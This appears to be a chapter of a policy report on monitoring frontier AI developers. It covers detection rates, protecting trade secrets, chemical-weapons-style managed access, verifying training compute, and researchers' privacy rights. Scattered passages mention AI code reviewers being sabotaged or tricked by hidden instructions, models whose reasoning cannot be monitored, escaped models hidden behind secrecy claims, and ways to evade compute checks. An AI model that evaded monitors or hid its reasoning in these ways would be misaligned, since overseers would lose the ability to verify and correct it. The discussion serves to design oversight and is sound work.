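A monitoring body can't know how many dangerous projects it misses unless somebody tests it. In an appendix to their polygraph study, the National Academies say that estimating the rates of both false alarms and missed cases requires historical data on performance. No such data exists for AI monitoring, so the body would have to start collecting it in its first year.

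Checking a random sample of unflagged projects wouldn't help much. In the broad scheme, the screen misses an average of 0.5 dangerous projects among the roughly 19,600 it doesn't flag. An auditor who examined 200 of those would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding a dangerous one.

Planted test cases work better. If a company agrees, an outside auditor could add a fictional chip purchase to the company's records, alter a copy of a safety log or send in a false tip, then see whether the monitoring body notices. Only the auditor and a few people at the company would know about the test. The auditor would reveal it before anyone took action against the company, and remove the false records afterwards.

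Tests like these can reveal that screening works less well than expected. In 2015, leaked results showed that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 out of 70 attempts.

A few tests give only a rough estimate. If the body found 18 of 20 planted cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. If it found 90 of 100, the range would be 82 to 95 per cent. Planted cases also measure only how well the body detects dangers the auditor has thought of.

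The body should keep a record of every real event that somebody else discovered first. For each one, reviewers should decide whether the body never collected the relevant information, collected it without seeing its importance, dropped the alarm too early, or failed to act in time. Before 1991 the IAEA had not collected most of the relevant information about Iraq, so better analysis of its files would not have solved the problem. In July 1994 the Japanese police had a signal and dropped it, which better escalation rules might have prevented.

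The monitoring body should publish its detection rate and its false alarm rate together, because it can improve either by making the other worse. The US Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 people in a polygraph programme had shown significant responses or provided substantive information. The National Research Council concluded that the test was so lenient that most major security threats who took it would have passed. The monitoring body could flag an equally low proportion of cases by ignoring all but the most obvious signals, so it should never describe a company as safe merely because the screen didn't flag it.

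A yearly report could give the number of alarms at each of the six steps, how many proved real, how long the files stayed open and how many planted cases the body found. It wouldn't need to name the companies or reveal which indicators had worked. A narrow scheme with eight alarms a year should publish the raw counts alongside its error rates, since a single mistake would change those rates considerably.

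## Protecting commercial secrets

An official following up an alarm may have to read a company's code, logs and test results, which also contain trade secrets that make up much of the company's value. A company that expects leaks will fight inspections in court, hand over as little as possible and tell its engineers to write less down, so a monitoring body that can't keep secrets will soon learn less.

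### What a company can lose, and to whom

Model weights are usually the most damaging secret to lose, because a thief who copies them gets a finished model without paying to train it. Training methods are valuable too. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $167 million, so a rival that learned how to halve the computing work would save more than $80 million on each run of that size. Even records of failed experiments can help a rival avoid repeating them. Customer data may include a hospital's records or a bank's plans, and a company that shows them to an inspector could break its contracts.

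Rivals would use these secrets to improve their products, and a foreign state might also use stolen weights for hacking or weapons research. A monitoring body that stored the secrets of twelve developers in one place would be an especially attractive target for spies. Companies also have reason to worry about the government. Officials could use the true cost of running a model to bargain down the price of a government contract, or pass a company's methods to a national laboratory working on the same problem.

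Inspectors may later work for a competitor of a company they have inspected. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) limits its inspectors to seven years in the job. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would regularly lose people who knew several developers' methods, so it would need a waiting period like the one proposed for embedded assessors.

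### Why inspections can make agreement harder

Rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both would save money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors would also learn things that could help the inspectors' side in a war or an arms race.

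In one mathematical model of agreements between states, inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter both sides from trying it. They must also reveal so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If deterrence requires a 60 per cent chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 40 per cent chance would expose too much, no agreement can work. If a better procedure raised the safe limit to 75 per cent, any chance of detection between 60 and 75 per cent would work. In the model, an inspection that revealed only whether a state was complying would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

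An official who treats every refusal of inspection as proof of guilt would misjudge a case like Iraq's. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the information to overthrow it. The United States reportedly did penetrate the UN inspection body.

The Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how narrower inspections can protect secrets. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later devised a sensor for the Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments accepted that some violations might go undetected.

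#### Applying the argument to AI companies

Coe and Vaynman studied states, which can refuse to sign a treaty. A company can't refuse a law in the same way, but it can make inspections slow and unproductive. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that a similar trade-off applies to corporate secrets, and suggests that methods good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies would probably protect companies too.

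*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement to declare large training runs. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training work, which together could reveal how a company organises its most valuable process. Even a simple certificate can leak information if the company has to produce one repeatedly, because the dates may show how often it runs experiments. Someone could combine the certificates with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until better AI can extract more from them.

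Daley therefore wants the inspected party to be able to check what monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Some information needs much less protection. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection gives away no secrets if the other side already knows everything it would reveal. For example, Epoch AI's public map already shows the locations of some large data centres.

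### Confidentiality law

American federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A company doesn't normally lose this protection by giving the information to a regulator in confidence. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises confidentiality and then discloses or uses a trade secret.

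The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from people who request public records. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. Commercial information counts as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

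Exempting a company's file from public records requests doesn't stop one agency from passing it to another. A 2002 federal law addresses this by restricting how officials can use information about critical infrastructure that companies submit voluntarily. They can't use it directly in a civil lawsuit against a company that submitted it in good faith, and may use it for other purposes only in limited cases, such as criminal investigations. An AI law could similarly keep safety reports from the officials who negotiate government contracts.

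A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authorisation can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be dismissed. These penalties should discourage careless leaks, but they can't make the information secret again, and they may not deter someone selling a method worth $80 million.

#### Protection in current AI laws

California's SB 53 lets developers remove material from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. Officials who pass a report to another agency must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, but this is a weak restriction because they can still send the report.

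The European Union's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk, and delete it when they no longer need it. These limits protect companies from open-ended searches, but investigators may not know which records are necessary until they have seen them. The law would work better if investigators could first examine a wider set of records on the company's premises and then copy only the relevant ones.

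### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Managed access lets inspectors answer a specific question while the site shields unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the most detailed rules for it. They work as follows:

1. **Declaration.** Every year, member states declare sites that work with certain chemicals. Guidance from DESNZ, the British energy department, explains that inspectors visit a selection of these sites to check the declarations.
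2. **Routine inspection.** The state and the OPCW may agree in advance what inspectors will see at a particular site. The law published by the Australian Government (2014) requires inspection plans to be consistent with such agreements.
3. **Challenge.** A member that suspects a violation can request an inspection of any facility in another member state, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block an abusive request, which takes a three-quarters majority.
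4. **Arrival.** The host state gets at least 12 hours' notice. While the two sides negotiate the boundary of the inspection, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site. The host must let them inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
5. **Shielding.** The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to the presence or absence of listed substances. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.
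6. **Another form of proof.** If the host restricts access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the object or room has nothing to do with a violation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.
7. **Reporting.** Inspectors report the facts relevant to compliance and protect other information they have seen. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the annex on confidentiality is as legally binding as the main articles.

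AI inspectors most need the sixth step, under which a company may choose how to answer a question but must still answer it. For example, an AI company could keep its model design secret if it let inspectors choose computing jobs at random from its chip records and showed them what each job was for.

AI inspectors couldn't allow 108 hours before entry, however, because a company could delete its logs or copy a model elsewhere within minutes. The company would need to preserve its records before negotiations began. Members have never used their right to a challenge inspection, so experience of managed access comes only from routine visits and practice exercises.

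### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no similar inspection system. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the protocol wouldn't make violations easier to verify and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

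The draft included rules for managed access, so writing them into a treaty isn't enough. Biology is harder to inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that states need more monitoring when they can't easily distinguish military from civilian technology. Drawing on this work, Daley explains that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and that the factory around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

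Chemical inspectors can often test for a listed substance and ignore everything else, but biological inspectors may find an organism with legitimate uses in vaccine research, and the particular strain may be the company's most valuable secret. Someone could also destroy a small culture before the inspectors arrived and regrow it afterwards.

American chemical manufacturers helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported its ratification, while drug companies opposed random visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Besides trade secrets, Daley mentions disputes over biodefence and export controls as obstacles, and Harack and colleagues say that great powers doubted secret violations would seriously threaten them.

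The comparison suggests that managed access works best when a question has a narrow factual answer. Asking whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations is closer to a chemical test, while asking whether research is dangerous is closer to the biological problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly note that one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A monitoring body should therefore ask narrower questions where it can, such as whether a model gained unauthorised network access or whether the company ran a promised test. Inspectors will need to see more to check for dangers that such questions don't cover.

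### Declaring nuclear research

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a model agreement adopted in 1997 after the discoveries in Iraq, extends declarations to some research that uses no nuclear material, though basic science is exempt. States that accept it must describe any nuclear fuel cycle research they fund, authorise or control. They must also make reasonable efforts to report private research on enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and treating certain nuclear wastes.

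The declaration gives a general description and a location, but not detailed results. The IAEA can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes as little as two hours if its inspectors are already at the site. The host may use managed access to protect commercial information, but not to stop the agency from checking credibly for undeclared nuclear work.

An AI company could make a similar declaration for each hazardous research topic. It might report that 40 people in a named office are studying how AI agents can improve their own training code, using 5 per cent of the company's chips. This would show inspectors where to look without revealing the company's methods. But the list of topics would need frequent updates, because the next important idea in AI is far harder to define than nuclear enrichment.

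### Technical ways to protect secrets

The simplest protection is for inspectors to review files at the company, on a computer the company controls, and to take away findings but no copies. This prevents mass theft, but inspectors could still memorise secrets, and they need a way to check that the company hasn't altered the files.

Companies can also provide summaries, such as the total computation each project used in a month. An inspector should trace a few randomly chosen totals to the original records, because otherwise the company could invent the totals. Both methods are ready to use, and auditors in other industries already rely on them.

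Automated reviewers would reduce what people need to see. Scher's AI code review, a more specific version of Shulman's machine inspectors, could also cover experiment logs and research documents. But even a one-line finding that some code contains a new training algorithm would interest a competitor, so the monitoring body would have to keep it confidential.

Scher says two problems remain unsolved. Inspectors need to confirm that the review happens every time, and they need to know that the reviewing AI is competent, isn't sabotaging the process and can't be tricked by instructions hidden in the code. Companies already sell AI tools that review code for bugs and security flaws. One of these could plausibly be adapted to find forbidden research, but trusting it to catch a dishonest developer is much harder.

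Special hardware could protect both sides' secrets when an evaluator tests a developer's model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would hide the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, and reveal only the result. Researchers have built a prototype with existing secure hardware. Hiding the questions also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass that particular test.

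A more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone check a claim without learning anything about the hidden data beyond what the claim reveals (*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, 2026). But *OVIG* (2026), a study of how to verify training, finds current proof systems too costly and difficult for routine use on large models. It also warns that secure hardware is still vulnerable to some attacks.

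| Method | Ready now? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Review on company premises | Yes | Inspectors can remember what they read |
| Summaries checked against random records | Yes | The company may leave out whole projects |
| AI review of code | Partly, with human supervision | The reviewer may miss or misjudge violations |
| Private tests on secure hardware | Prototype | Attackers may defeat the hardware |
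| Sensors and network taps on AI chips | No | Engineers must still build and attack-test much of the equipment |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a frontier training run | No | The computing cost is too high |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready, but expect that states could evade most chip-based and external devices until research advances. Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Both groups assume that a state may be trying hard to cheat, so a national regulator dealing with a mostly law-abiding company can start with weaker verification.

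### Checking a training run without learning the method

Suppose a law limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company declares the run from the earlier example: 30,000 H100 chips for 100 days at one-third utilisation, or 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The inspector must check the declaration without learning how the company trained the model.

The run exceeded the limit if average utilisation was above 38.6 per cent. Power meters might help to rule that out. If they could measure utilisation to within 10 per cent of its value, a reading of 33.3 per cent would mean that actual utilisation was at most 36.7 per cent, or 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit. With an error of 20 per cent, utilisation could be as high as 40 per cent, and the inspector couldn't be sure that the run had stayed within the limit.

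A stronger check is to repeat parts of the training. Before the run, the company gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of the untrained model and the code. During the run, it saves the model at 1,000 evenly spaced points and immediately sends a fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprints don't reveal the method, but they prevent the company from changing the copies later.

The inspector then picks 60 of the 1,000 segments at random. For each one, a sealed computer on the company's premises, which both sides have examined, loads the model saved at the start of the segment, repeats the training and counts the operations. If it reaches the next saved model, allowing for small numerical differences, the company didn't need more computing work than it declared for that segment. The computer reports only whether the segment passed.

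If 5 per cent of the segments were false, 60 checks would find at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar pass-or-fail check for fine-tuning, which means adjusting an already trained model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) also uses secure hardware to recheck randomly chosen steps and issue a certificate, but its purpose is to prove that training protected personal data.

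| Subject | What the inspector sees | What the company withholds | What the certificate confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Number of chips, seals on the power meters | Network design, meter readings | Power use is consistent with the declared work |
| Training | Dates, fingerprints, 60 pass-or-fail results | Code, data, saved models | The sampled segments match the records |
| Start and finish | Fingerprints of both models | Weights | The model started untrained, and the company now uses the finished version |
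| Total | Whether it is below 10²⁶ | Exact total and utilisation | The checks found no breach of the limit |

The exact total stays secret because an inspector who knew it, along with the chips and dates, could calculate utilisation. That would show a rival how efficiently the company's engineers work.

Repeating 60 segments would take 4.3 million chip-hours, which would cost about $8.6 million at $2 per chip-hour and occupy a sealed cluster of 1,000 chips for 180 days. Checking a random tenth of each segment would cut the time to 18 days, but it could miss a segment that was only partly false. Nobody has shown that the whole procedure works for a frontier model, so today an inspector would have to combine on-site review with billing and power records and accept more uncertainty.

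Even a perfect certificate would not rule out that the company had trained the model on answers written by a larger, undeclared model, or had run another project on chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues also stress that compliance with a computing limit doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### When a secrecy claim may hide danger

Companies can use trade secrecy to conceal a failed test or an escaped model, and sometimes the secret itself is dangerous. For example, a new training method might make a model much better at research but also make its reasoning impossible to monitor. The company would have a real commercial reason to hide the method, even though the public would have good reason to worry about it.

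SB 53 lets the developer decide first what to remove from a published document. The developer must explain each redaction and keep the original, which helps in a later investigation, but the law provides no regular review of whether the redactions were justified.

Public-records law has a procedure for disputes over confidential business information. A federal agency normally notifies a company before releasing information the company has marked confidential, and the company can object or sue. If the agency withholds the information and the requester sues, the agency must justify withholding it, and a judge can read the documents in private. This works for deciding what the public may see, but a lawsuit is too slow when an inspector needs to know whether a model is still dangerous.

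American chemical safety law is a better starting point. Since a reform in 2016, companies have had to justify most secrecy claims when they make them. The Environmental Protection Agency reviews most claims to keep a chemical's identity secret and at least a quarter of the others. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them, and companies generally can't keep health and safety studies secret. For AI, a two-year limit would be more sensible because methods go out of date quickly.

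An AI law could let companies hide how a model works, but not whether it escaped, failed a safety test or ran without a promised safeguard. A company would give the monitoring body the full document at once and mark what it wanted to keep from other agencies and the public. If officials disputed the markings, an independent reviewer with technical training would have 14 days to decide, and either side could appeal to a judge in a closed hearing. Officials could warn the victim of an attack without waiting for the decision.

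The company might refuse to show even the monitoring body a particular file. The reviewer could then accept other evidence, such as a private test or a check by one approved inspector, as in the sixth step of chemical managed access. If the company offers nothing that answers the question, the monitoring body should record it as unanswered and treat the refusal as a reason to investigate further.

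## Protecting researchers' rights and privacy

A researcher whose name enters a government file can lose a job, a grant or a visa, and may never find out why. Companies lose money when their secrets leak, but they have lawyers to fight back.

Monitoring can burden people in three ways. Officials can search a company's premises and records, watch individual researchers, or restrict what anyone may study or publish. A monitoring scheme can involve one of these without the others. For example, a company can report its training compute without anybody reading an engineer's email or delaying a paper's publication.

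### Which methods fall hardest on people

The table lists methods by the burden they place on people, from lightest to heaviest. Most come from Scher's catalogue, but Scher ranked them by overall benefits and drawbacks, not by their effect on rights.

| Method | What it takes from a person | Type of burden |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and chip reports | Almost nothing, since the figures describe machines | Search of the company |
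| Review of company records and code | Privacy of work that carries the person's name | Search of the company |
| Signed statements that nobody is doing forbidden work | A signature, and blame if the statement is false | Mild surveillance |
| Registration of research plans, review before publication | Freedom to choose a topic and publish on time | Limit on research |
| Interviews | An hour or two, and the risk of saying something damaging | Surveillance |
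| Monitoring software on work devices | Privacy of messages and searches, all day | Surveillance |
| Secure workplaces without personal phones | Contact with family and friends during the day | Surveillance |
| Lie detector tests | Answers to private questions, and a result that may be wrong | Surveillance |
| Secret tracking outside work | Privacy of travel, spending and friendships | Surveillance |
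| Stings | Trust in colleagues, and possibly liberty | Surveillance |

Signed statements are an inexpensive way to monitor research. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions of a company periodically declare that nobody there is doing or planning forbidden research, much as American chief executives must personally certify financial reports. He expects this to fail against a highly competent cheater.

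The details of each measure could change this order. For example, software that raises an alarm only when somebody copies model weights burdens researchers less than a compulsory interview with an officer who can cancel a visa.

In a sting, officials might pose as recruiters for a secret laboratory, or as its staff trying to rent chips. Researchers, who often change employers, would then have to wonder whether every unusual job offer was a sting. Stings are also meant to catch people committing crimes, and most frontier research is legal.

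The ten indicators in the sample set rarely require anything from the lower half of the table. The share of research that AI leads is the awkward one, because Anthropic calculated it partly from employees' Slack messages. A company can do this calculation internally and report only the percentage.

### American law on searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, but officials can inspect a business more easily. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away. They can get one without suspecting a violation by showing a judge that they chose the business under a neutral plan, such as a random sample.

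*New York v. Burger* (1987) created a wider exception. Police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because dismantling vehicles was a "closely regulated" business. Inspectors can search such a business without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest in regulating it, the rules wouldn't work without such inspections, and a statute limits when, where and what they may search.

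In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to extend that exception to hotels. A city rule required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the rule by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels still had to keep the registers, a requirement nobody had challenged.

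Frontier AI probably isn't a closely regulated industry yet, since the first state law took effect only in 2026. A legislature could try to make it one, and the attacks that AI agents carried out that year would help its case. Following *Patel* would be safer. A monitoring body could require a company to keep logs and hand them over on request, but let the company go to a judge before any penalty applied. The Court also said police could guard a hotel register until a hearing, and an AI law could similarly order a company to preserve its logs while a judge considered the request. Officials should plan on getting a warrant for unannounced visits, except in an emergency.

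These cases protect the company, which may have little reason to defend its staff. Employers own the work laptops and usually reserve the right to monitor them. But if the government requires the monitoring, the Fourth Amendment can apply. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had encouraged them. It upheld the tests on safety grounds, so a court might also accept narrow device monitoring at a frontier developer.

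People have more protection outside work. Since *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police have generally needed a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone location records. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, but the ban doesn't apply to the government.

### European privacy and data protection

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights applied it to company offices after French investigators had raided 56 companies without a judge's permission. Later judgments suggest that a thorough court review after a search can make up for the lack of a warrant.

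The leading case on monitoring staff is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company dismissed an engineer after recording his messages, including private ones to his fiancée and brother, on an account he had opened for customer enquiries. The court found a violation because Romanian judges hadn't properly checked whether he knew how far the monitoring went, whether the employer had a good reason for it, or whether something less intrusive would have worked. Employers can still monitor work accounts, but an AI company that secretly logged everything its researchers typed would have trouble passing that test.

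Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may collect personal data only for a stated purpose, must take no more than it needs and must delete the data when the purpose ends. These limits cover information that is already public, so a monitoring body that tracked researchers through their professional profiles would need a legal basis for each file. A statute can provide that basis, but employees' consent usually can't, because people find it hard to refuse an employer. The regulation doesn't cover national security work, which is a large gap if an intelligence agency does the monitoring.

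Blanket collection is even riskier. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications for at least six months, even without any suspicion of wrongdoing. A compulsory register of the 20 million people in the broad scheme, which counts software engineers as well as AI researchers, would reveal less than phone records, but it would invite the same objection.

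### Code, papers and free speech

The US government once treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but officials told him he needed an export licence. He sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before anyone hears it. The court reasoned that source code can count as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding precedent.

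Two other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be speech but allowed more regulation of what it does. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms people write to train a model, but not its weights, which are instructions to a machine and too numerous for people to discuss individually. A company's proprietary algorithms may also get less protection than Bernstein's academic work.

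How hard a restriction is to defend depends on the standard a court applies. *Unsettled Law* (2024) explains that intermediate scrutiny requires a law to serve an important interest by means substantially related to it, while strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law. Mark and Scher think a scheme to classify AI research would face an even harder test, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect a licensing system for releasing models to fare better if it had proper procedures.

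Most monitoring doesn't stop anyone from publishing, but a duty to report can raise a free speech problem if it forces a company to give opinions. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies explain how they defined hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to report chip numbers or a break-in is much easier to defend because it asks only for facts.

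Monitoring becomes censorship when it includes review before publication. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. A court order is similarly unlikely to keep an AI training method secret if the method fits in a short paper.

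Scientists can agree to withhold results without being ordered to. Mark and Scher recall that in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld results showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a mistake in measuring graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But silence can also attract attention, as it did when the disappearance of American papers alerted Flyorov.

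### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. The FBI's director warned that China used researchers and graduate students as "non-traditional collectors", and the department began examining universities as well as companies.

In almost three years, the China Initiative produced 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the government gave no evidence of economic espionage in any of the four. Many of the cases concerned whether a scientist had disclosed work in China to a university or funding agency.

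Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding such links, and he spent nearly a year on leave. CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out* reports that an Energy Department official then told prosecutors that Chen hadn't been required to disclose any of them. His was one of eight cases against Chinese-born researchers that the Justice Department dropped within a year. According to Thomas (2022), in *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*, Franklin Tao, a chemist in Kansas, was acquitted of his fraud charges in September 2022. An appeals court threw out his one remaining conviction in 2024.

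The programme had successes outside universities. A court sentenced Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet engine designs, to 20 years in prison. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) argues that Chinese espionage is systematic and that insiders are an important part of it. That may well be right, but it doesn't justify using a person's origin as an indicator of espionage. Yeh's *DOJ scraps the China Initiative* cites an MIT Technology Review count in which nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Guo's *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report* (2021) describes a separate study of economic espionage cases, which found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to face charges and significantly less likely to be convicted. One would expect that pattern if investigators were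 acting on weaker evidence against them.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. It denied choosing cases by ethnicity, but accepted that the programme had created a perception of bias.

#### The survey of scientists of Chinese descent

*Caught in the crossfire*, published by Xie, Lin and colleagues in 2023, reports on a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, carried out between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 35 per cent felt unwelcome in the United States, 72 per cent didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 42 per cent were afraid of conducting research. SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, highlights another finding, that 45 per cent were avoiding applying for federal grants. Zhuang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that fear was greatest among engineers, computer scientists and life scientists. AI developers recruit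 engineers and computer scientists.

The survey's percentages are a poor measure of how much fear the initiative caused. People who were already worried may have been more likely to answer the online poll, which had no earlier round for comparison and followed a wave of hate crimes against Asian Americans during the pandemic. The results are still worrying, because research suffers when scientists avoid federal grants out of fear, whatever their exact share.

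#### Did scientists produce less?

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, measured scientists' behaviour rather than their feelings. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 its investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. Because the investigations scrutinised grants and affiliations rather than intercepting messages, the study is only indirect evidence about closer surveillance.

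The researchers compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between the groups changed after 2018. Relative to the comparison group, scientists with Chinese links published 2.1 per cent fewer biomedical papers, and citations of their work fell by 10.1 per cent. Some of the 12 scientists the researchers interviewed said they were less willing to start projects with Chinese partners.

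The main weakness is that COVID-19 disrupted two of the three years after the investigations began, and may have disrupted work with China especially badly. Jia and colleagues reply that the decline started in 2019 and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. That is a good but incomplete answer. The scientists with Chinese links also started with more than three times as many citations as the other group, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for the differences between them. Citations could also have fallen partly because scientists in China stopped citing American colleagues.

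Even so, the affected group included about 160 scientists for every one under investigation. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the harm fell on people nobody had accused. A monitoring body that counted only its own investigations would miss nearly all of this harm.

### Could a catastrophe justify the intrusion?

People who fear a catastrophe can accept all this evidence and still favour surveillance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that societies already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. It admits that its draft treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but argues that an uncontrolled race would create more.

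The argument for surveillance is hard to dismiss. Suppose close surveillance of 50,000 researchers lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people by 1 in 10,000. That would save 1,000 lives on average, and many people would accept a considerable loss of privacy in return.

But the result depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which nobody has measured. Surveillance should also be judged by how much it adds to what compute reports, inspections and whistleblowers would reveal without it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 an independent federal board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Surveillance of AI researchers could do as badly, because a secret group can work with a handful of chips and most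 alarms would be false. If it drove safety researchers out of the field, it could make a disaster more likely.

Officials may also use the powers against critics. In 1963 the FBI got permission to tap Martin Luther King's phone because it suspected that one of his advisers was a communist. The bureau later sent him recordings of his private life and an anonymous letter, which he understood as urging him to kill himself. An official with files on AI researchers could look for embarrassing material on a scientist who opposed a military contract, or investigate the competitors of a company whose owner had friends in government. Scher warned of this kind of misuse.

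Surveillance powers also tend to last longer than the emergencies that prompted them. In October 2001, Congress passed the section of the Patriot Act that the government later used to collect the phone records. It set most of the section to expire at the end of 2005, but kept renewing it until 2020.

The catastrophe argument is much stronger for temporary, targeted measures. If an inspector has evidence that a team is hiding a dangerous model, reading that team's messages for a month could prevent great harm. The same argument gives little support for watching 50,000 people in case one of them does something wrong.

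### Watching AI systems instead of people

As AI takes over more research, a monitor could watch the AI systems instead of the people. Scher claims that this raises fewer objections, citing Mark and Scher. That paper covers free speech, administrative law and due process, but not searches. Scher's claim draws support from the paper's argument that an AI system is unlikely to have speech rights of its own, but not from its conclusion that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with an AI system.

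The claim holds up fairly well for AI agents working inside a company. Their logs consist mostly of code, commands and test results, which raise few privacy concerns. The logs also contain instructions and comments from engineers, so the company should remove names before an inspector reads them.

Monitoring a public chatbot means monitoring the people who use it. Scher proposes, among other methods, running automated classifiers over everything that goes into and comes out of AI models, including users' prompts, to detect forbidden research. These classifiers would scan what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. Scher says the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant chips, so making it more reliable would also make it more intrusive.

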